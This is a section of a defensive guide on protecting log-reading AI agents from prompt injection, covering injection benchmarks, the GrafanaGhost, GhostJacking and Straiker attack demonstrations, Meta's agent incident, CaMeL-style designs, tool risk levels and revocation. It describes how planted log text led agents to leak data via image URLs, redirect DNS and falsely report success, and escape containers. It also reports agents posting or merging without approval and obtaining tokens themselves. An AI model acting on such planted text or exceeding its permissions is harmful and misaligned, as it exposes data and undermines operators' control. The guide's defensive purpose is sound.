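Repeating an attack can be less effective than the simple formula for independent attempts predicts. VentureBeat describes results from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. Apparently, the attack succeeded early in some situations and never worked in others.

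The same model in a restricted coding environment resisted all 200 attempts, so an operator can't apply a rate measured on one kind of work to another. Additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% attack success rate to 57.1%, which still gives an attacker better than even odds.

Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they can practise. Someone attacking team B's agent can find out or guess which model it uses, then try attacks on a private copy of the setup until one works. Only the finished text has to appear in team B's logs. *LogJack* cites earlier research in which attacks adapted to each defence defeated all eight defences tested.

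Sonnet 4.6 ran none of *LogJack*'s planted commands in April (0 of 160), but Tenet's firewall-log attack usually worked against the same model in August. The two tests used different agent software as well as different texts, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the April result did not show that the model would resist planted commands in general.

Larger samples don't solve this, because the confidence limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Even 35,000 trials in which obvious orders always failed would be weak evidence of how a model handles a convincing false diagnosis. Pandey and Bhujang found a similar problem with simulations. Their simple simulated model, built from earlier published results, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling task with no defence, but those orders never fooled the real model. An operator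 who relied on that prediction and tested mainly direct orders would have neglected the false claims of authority that did work.

### Results for newer models

Newer models do considerably better on published tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports results on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios that cover coding, other tool use and graphical interfaces. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and kept those that had worked well across several models. The attackers' aims, such as stealing or destroying data, are close to what the operator of a log agent would worry about.

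The table shows the chance that an attacker finds at least one successful attack within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. For an agent that reads logs and writes code, the most relevant figures for Fable 5.1 are 0.3% on coding and 0.0% on tool use. Most of Fable 5.1's failures were with graphical interfaces, which such an agent rarely needs.

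The coding figure reflects Anthropic's product more than the model alone, because a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity work diverted about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. The diversion made little difference to the overall attack success rate. Attackers succeeded in 1 of 1,653 diverted runs and 4 of 5,471 others.

None of the attacks was written for Fable 5.1, so 1.0% is probably too low for an attacker who has studied that model. Anthropic explains that models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because the attackers tailored their texts to them. It left those models out, which makes the comparison fairer.

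Tests with adapted attacks also show progress. In coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, such attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises an earlier Anthropic system card.

OpenAI publishes separate figures for direct and indirect injection, and indirect attacks succeed far more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, worked about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones.

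Planted text in a log is always an indirect attack, so the 99.99% figure doesn't apply to a log agent. The other figure means that 2.87% of attacks succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 24 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks and tasks, so these numbers don't show that GPT-6 Sol is many times easier to attack than Fable 5.1.

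Both developers have released newer models since. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), again has a section on prompt injection. Someone choosing a model now should start with the newest cards and look for the rate for indirect injection in coding or tool use, the number of attempts, whether the attackers adapted to the model, and which safeguards were on. An operator who calls the model from other software may not get safeguards that come with the developer's own product.

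### Testing one's own agent

None of these benchmarks used team B's prompt, tools or log format, and each of those can change the result. The team can run a smaller test of its own along the lines of *LogJack*:

1. Run the agent with its real system prompt on a test copy of the log store, and intercept its commands so that none takes effect.
2. Write at least 300 different attack texts, mostly false diagnoses and false claims of authority, and put them in the fields that outsiders' markers reached during the inventory check.
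3. Add a similar number of harmless records, including old incident reports with the repair steps in them.
4. Record every dangerous command and every harmful recommendation, including ones that differ from the planted text. Have a person check a sample of the scores.
5. Let someone who has seen the failures and near misses write a second set of attacks against the same agent.

If the first set produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.2%, at least for attacks of that type, which is too high to justify giving the agent more permissions. The test is much more useful for ruling a model out. If one candidate runs the attacker's command in 6 of 300 trials and another in none, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and the team has good reason to prefer the second.

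The second set of attacks is likely to be more informative than the first, even if it is much smaller. The team should keep both and rerun them whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the tools. *LogJack*'s active and passive prompts differed by only two short sentences, but GPT-4o ran more than half of the planted commands under the active prompt and none under the passive one.

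## Restricting the agent's actions and outbound connections

No published test shows that a model will always resist planted text, so the operator also has to limit what a misled agent can change and where it can send data.

### Four levels of authority

An agent can have one of four levels of authority over production systems. Each level includes the powers and risks of the levels listed above it in the table.

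| Level | What team B's agent may do | What it could still do if misled |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Query telemetry and report why search is slow | Leak what it has read, or give an engineer a false diagnosis |
| Propose a code change | Open a pull request | Put private data or harmful code in the pull request |
| Act after approval | Restart a service or change its settings once an engineer agrees | Use false evidence to persuade the engineer to approve a harmful action |
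| Act alone | Make the same changes without asking | Do anything its permissions allow before anyone notices |

Letting an agent propose changes is riskier if the company's test system automatically runs the code in every new pull request, because harmful code would run before a reviewer had seen it. Such a test system should have no production credentials and no internet connection.

The operator should set the level through the agent's tools and credentials, because instructions not to change anything failed to stop some models in *LogJack*. An agent can have different levels for different actions. For example, Team B's agent might be allowed to restart one copy of a search service without approval, but only to propose changes to code.

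### GrafanaGhost: leaking data without changing anything

Grafana is widely used software for displaying telemetry, and it includes an AI assistant that can read logs. In April 2026, the security company Noma described an attack that could make the assistant leak private data, and named it GrafanaGhost. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* and SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* give Noma's account:

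1. The attacker, who has no login, places hidden instructions where the assistant will read them.
2. A user works with a log entry, and the assistant processes the instructions in the background. The model refused Noma's first attempts, but a particular keyword made it treat the instructions as legitimate.
3. The assistant tries to display an image from the attacker's server. The image's web address contains the private data.
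4. The request for the image delivers the data to the attacker.

A Grafana check meant to block outside images misread some addresses as internal, while the user's browser treated them as external. Noma said the attack needed no action by the user and left nothing for a security team to notice.

Grafana Labs fixed the flaw but disputes much of this account. Its security chief, Joe McManus, told CyberScoop that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had pointed them out. He also said that no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud and that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the bug. In a longer version of the statement, quoted in Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*, he said there was no reasonable way to trigger an exploit. According to a short summary on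 daily.dev, Noma rejected this and said the attack took fewer than two steps and showed the user no warning.

The two companies contradict each other about the warning, so it is hard to say how likely a real attack was, but they agree that the image check had a flaw. Even if Grafana is otherwise right, a persistent user could have overridden the assistant's warnings and sent out private data just by displaying an answer. Bradley Smith, of the security company BeyondTrust, told SecurityWeek that the risk depended on whether a company had switched on the AI features and limited outbound connections.

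The assistant needed no tool for sending messages or changing systems, so engineers would not have found this route by reviewing a list of its tools. The simplest protection is to display an agent's answers as plain text. If engineers need charts, trusted software can draw them from the data, so the model never supplies an image address.

### What limits on outbound connections miss

Operators can block an agent's outbound connections by default and allow only the destinations it needs. For team B's agent, these might be the log store, the profile store, the code repository and the model provider. A proxy or firewall outside the agent's machine should enforce the list, because a misled agent with shell access might change settings on its own machine.

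This stops an agent from sending data straight to an attacker's server, but several other routes remain.

| Route | Why the block misses it | Additional limit |
|---|---|---|
| An image in the agent's answer | The engineer's browser makes the request | Display plain text |
| An upload to the attacker's account on a permitted service | The destination is on the list | Have the proxy supply the account and credential |
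| A web request hidden in proposed code | Another machine runs the code later | Limit connections from test and production machines too |
| A ticket, pull request or catalogue entry | The agent needs to write there | Check who can read the destination |

The second route is related to a flaw Tenet found in Anthropic's Claude Desktop. According to SC Media, an attacker could put an access token from their own, more permissive environment into a document. The gateway meant to limit Claude Desktop's connections then accepted this token and let data out. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. A gateway should take its rules from the session the operator set up and reject any token in the material the agent reads.

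On shared infrastructure, the last route is the most important because data can leak without leaving the company. For example, team B's agent might quote a customer's search in a ticket that team C can read. In network traffic, this would look like an ordinary connection to the ticketing system.

To prevent this, a trusted service can compare the readers of the destination with the readers of everything the agent has read in the session. If $R(x)$ is the set of people allowed to read $x$, the agent may write to destination $d$ after reading sources $s_1$ to $s_n$ only if

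$$R(d) \subseteq R(s_1) \cap R(s_2) \cap \dots \cap R(s_n)$$

For example, the agent may have read team B's private logs and a dashboard that all three teams can see. Only team B can see both, so the agent can then write to B's private tickets but not to the company-wide performance catalogue.

The rule is strict enough to block useful findings. Once the agent has read a single line of team B's logs, it can't record in the catalogue that a shared library copies a list unnecessarily. The team could allow an exception for a few fixed fields, such as the library's name and the share of processor time it wastes, or have an engineer approve each entry.

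### GhostJacking and Straiker's demonstration

Two demonstrations in August 2026, both by security companies that sell protection for agents, showed what planted text can do when an agent can change systems.

The first was GhostJacking, Tenet's name for its attacks through Cloudflare's firewall log, Datadog and Sentry. In the Cloudflare version, an agent read a false finding in the log and tried to fix it by changing the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find its systems, so that they pointed to the attacker. It then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek. In the Datadog version, a false alert led an agent to run the attacker's command and expose cloud credentials.

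Tenet counted at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup potentially susceptible to ghostjacking, according to SC Media. Six of them were confirmed Fortune 500 companies, or about 1% of that list. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but this seems to be based on the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). Tenet's count is a better guide because a company is exposed only if its agent can both read outsiders' text and act on it. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes that all the attacks were laboratory tests and that nobody has confirmed one against a real company.

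Straiker, another security company, built a fictional coffee shop with an agent that repaired faults without asking for approval. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes how an attacker used a failed login to plant a false alert in the shop's telemetry. The agent followed the repair plan in the alert and started a container that the attacker had designed. From that container, the attacker took over the host machine, encrypted the shop's files and replaced its website with a ransom demand.

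Arrucha describes one staged attack and gives no success rate, so it can't show how often such an attack would work. It is more useful for showing which permissions made the damage possible. The agent's normal work was restarting unhealthy programs, adding copies of services and reversing bad releases. The agent also had permission to create arbitrary new containers, which none of these tasks requires.

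Tenet's first recommendation is to deny outbound access by default. Tenet overstates the protection when it says that this alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak. The Cloudflare attack needed no download because the agent changed the DNS records through a connection it was supposed to have. In Straiker's demonstration, the attacker's software downloaded the ransomware after escaping onto the host, so a limit on the agent's own machine would not have applied.

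A rule in the cluster, which the shop didn't have, would have been more effective. Kubernetes can check every request to start a container, whoever sends it, and reject any that would give the container control of the host. Unlike an injection detector, such a rule doesn't have to recognise an attack, so an attacker couldn't get past it by rewording the injected text.

An operator who wants automatic repairs can give the agent a few narrow tools instead of general access to the cluster. These tools also need limits. For example, a rollback tool should accept only recent versions with no known security flaws, because downgrading a service was one of the harmful fixes in the AIOpsDoom experiments.

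### Cloudflare's risk levels for tools

Cloudflare applies such limits to individual tools through WriteGuard, the layer in front of its internal MCP servers. These servers all began as read-only. As staff asked for agents that could take action, Cloudflare gave each tool one of four risk levels. Roe-Meschke and Johnson give these examples:

| Risk level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Read only | Search issues; read a proposed code change |
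| Minimal impact | Add a reaction; mark a notification as read |
| Contained write | Add a comment; propose a code change; update a field in an issue |
| Critical | Merge code; start a production deployment; delete records in bulk |

A tool's level affects whether WriteGuard records and allows calls to it. A separate setting turns each tool on or off. In one example, an engineer asks an agent to help review a code change, and the agent tries to merge it without being asked. Merging at Cloudflare usually starts a deployment, so the merge tool is rated critical and switched off. WriteGuard records the attempt and blocks the call before the tool's code runs.

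Cloudflare put these controls on the server side because users can disable controls in the agent's own software. A shared layer also saves work because each new tool needs only a few lines of configuration. The company's portal connected 13 MCP servers in April 2026 and now connects 27.

The levels work well for rating damage but less well for rating leaks. Cloudflare's sample configuration rates sending an email as a contained write, the same as adding a comment. But one email to an outsider could expose a customer's data, even if it changes little inside the company. An operator with several tenants should give each tool a second rating based on who can read its output.

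The risk of a general-purpose tool is also hard to rate. In Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration, the agent could make changes through a single "execute" tool that gave access to Cloudflare's programming interface. If one tool can both add a comment and redirect a company's email, the operator has to treat every call as critical. Separate tools for the few permitted actions would avoid this problem.

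### Meta's March 2026 incident and the limits of human approval

Human approval is the usual safeguard for critical actions, but an incident at Meta in March 2026 showed that it can fail even without an attacker. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information, the agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval.

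A Meta employee followed incorrect advice from an AI agent and exposed company and user data to other employees who were not authorised to see it. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports more than two. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

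Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said "no user data was mishandled". Clayton also told The Verge that the agent only answered a question, and that a human could have given the same bad advice. The person who followed the advice knew it came from a bot and could have prevented the incident by checking further.

Meta is right that people also give bad advice, and a single incident can't show whether agents do so more often. The Verge replies that a person might have tested the answer or thought harder before sharing it, which is plausible. But the agent's unauthorised post was a separate failure that Meta could have prevented more easily. If posting to the forum had required approval, the engineer could at least have reviewed the answer first.

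The wrong advice is harder to deal with. The employee followed it even though a label identified the author as a bot. In effect, anyone who carries out a read-only agent's recommendation is approving it, usually without a formal review. An automatic check on the change would help whether the idea came from a person or an agent. For example, a script could hold back any change that would let more people read a dataset.

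Approval also works badly if an agent asks for it too often. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Checking 200 requests a day at one minute each would take more than three hours, and few engineers would stay careful throughout.

Some harmful actions never appear in a request for approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs permission to install packages. A misled agent could instead reference a malicious package in the code, leaving the engineer to install it when the build fails.

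For the few actions that do need approval, ordinary software should write the request. The agent can make a false diagnosis more convincing by adding accurate details about the system, so its own explanation should not be the main evidence. A request from team B's agent might look like this:

```
Action:        restart 1 of 10 copies of search-rank
Requested by:  search-agent, session s-4821, for engineer-b
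Evidence:      212 errors with code 503 since 14:00 (from the log store)
Outside text:  the agent has read shoppers' search terms in this session
Expires:       14:50
```

The software should then run exactly the action shown. If the agent later wants to restart all ten copies, it has to ask again.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Approval relies on a person to spot a bad action. An alternative is to design the agent so that untrusted text can't determine its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs. The table shows how they apply to team B.

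| Design | How it could work for team B | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model turns an engineer's request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any logs | Change what those calls contain, such as the text of a report |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each log record and answers yes or no; ordinary code counts the answers | Make the model give the wrong answer for that record |
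| Dual model | One model chooses actions; another, without tools, reads the logs | Put false information into the second model's answer |
| Code, then execute | The first model writes a complete program before anyone reads the logs | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the engineer's original message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

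The last design helps when the planted text is in the request itself, for instance in an error message that an engineer has pasted into the chat. The action selector is the safest of the six for logs, but it can't investigate a fault because it never returns query results to the model.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the fifth design. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. A quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

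For team B, the planning model might write this program:

```python
lines = read_logs(service="search-index", minutes=60)
cause = quarantined_model("What is the main error?", lines,
                          choices=["timeout", "bad_input", "other"])
if cause == "timeout":
    restart_one_copy("search-index")
add_ticket(team="b", text=cause)
```

Planted text in the logs might make the quarantined model answer "timeout" and cause an unnecessary restart. It can't make the program install software, because the program has no line that does so. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this remaining influence branch steering. Because of it, every action in the program has to be one the operator could tolerate at the wrong moment.

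### What these designs cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent uses four specialised agents to answer questions about industrial equipment. With CaMeL on each agent, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

Most of the failures occurred because the program was already fixed and the agent could not change it in response to what it found. This is a serious drawback for investigating faults, where the answer to one query usually determines the next. An ordinary agent that finds slow database calls can then examine the database, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. In some tests, an agent also returned data for a different period or machine from the one requested, and the program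 did not detect the mismatch and kept running.

Designs of this kind performed well against attacks that adapt to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Two less restrictive systems, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most 7 points but were less secure. Progent limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts sensitive inputs only if they can be traced to the user. On GPT-4o mini, 7.7% of the adapted attacks still worked against Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence. PIGuard, an injection detector, stopped all the standard attacks on that model but let through 28% of the adapted ones.

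Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when requests were vague. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content, such as a to-do list on a website, determine the action. For more specific requests, the rates were between 43% and 64%. The tasks involved banking, messaging and travel, so the figures won't apply exactly to logs. Still, "investigate this alert and fix it" leaves the action open in the same way, unlike "count the errors in the search service by type".

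CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass text to each other. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, in which every agent used CaMeL, a coordinating agent collected job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator's request contained the summary, which included an instruction planted in the database. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the details to an outsider.

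The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and data. The planning model receives the instruction, which must not contain anything from a tool's results. The data travels separately, and only the running program can use it. The change lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

In a second benchmark, with 949 attack trials per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The zero rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attacks did not adapt to the defence and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. Stronger evidence is that every attack that succeeded against ordinary CaMeL used the route that multi-CaMeL closes. The interpreter can still miss some indirect ways in which untrusted data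 affects a value, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that this could let untrusted text through.

Team B's nightly search for slow functions follows the same steps every time, so a fixed program could run it. For open-ended investigations, a read-only agent that chooses its own queries is probably more practical. If a repair is needed, it can be proposed by a separate agent that receives only fixed fields, such as the service and the error code.

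Coding agents need a similar arrangement for outside documentation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert the documentation into a strict list of functions, with names limited to, for instance, 30 characters. The coding agent would not see the explanations and examples, which are often the most helpful part.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

An automatic limit on an agent's actions can reduce the damage it does before anyone notices a problem. In Cloudflare's hypothetical case of Joe, the agent closed thousands of tickets before anyone stopped it. If the software had paused any session after 50 closed tickets, an engineer would have had only 50 to check.

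Tenet recommends a kill switch as well, and PointGuard AI sells software with both kinds of control. The switch should be in the gateway or proxy that handles the agent's tool calls, where the agent can't change it. Someone on call should be able to use it without working out which agent is at fault, since blocking all agents' writes for ten minutes usually does less harm than letting a faulty one continue.

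For an agent with its own identity, the full procedure could be:

1. Block the agent's tool calls at the gateway. This takes effect even if the agent's program is still running.
2. Stop its sessions, its scheduled jobs and any other agents it has started.
3. Disable its identity and revoke its tokens, including any that users have lent it. Check for tokens that it obtained itself, as Azure SRE Agent once did.
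4. Save the transcript and audit records before anything deletes them.
5. Look for anything the agent left behind, such as new containers, changed settings, open pull requests or notes in its memory.
6. Reverse the harmful changes, and replace every password or key that the agent may have exposed.

If the agent uses an employee's permissions, as Cloudflare's agents do, disabling the employee's account to stop the agent would lock out the employee too. The operator needs to be able to revoke the agent's session separately, which is another reason to record a session identifier with every call.

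Revoking a token may not work immediately. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If tokens last an hour and the operator revokes an agent's access at 14:10, the agent might still be able to read logs until 15:10. Five-minute tokens would reduce the delay to at most five minutes, as long as the operator also prevents the agent from renewing them. Blocking the agent at the gateway stops its access during the delay only if it has no other route to the service.

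Straiker's demonstration shows why the fifth step is necessary. The agent noticed that the shop was down and kept trying to repair it, but the attacker's software undid each repair for 20 minutes, then shut down as Straiker had programmed it to. Stopping the agent would not have stopped the attacker's software, which was running independently by then. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GhostJacking can also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools, so restarting the same agent could bring the problem back. Building a new agent from a clean configuration with an empty memory is safer.

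Operators should practise revoking an agent's access before they need to. A tester can have a harmless agent query the log store every few seconds, revoke its access, and measure how long the queries keep working. The tester should then try each of the agent's old credentials from another machine, because an attacker may have copied one.
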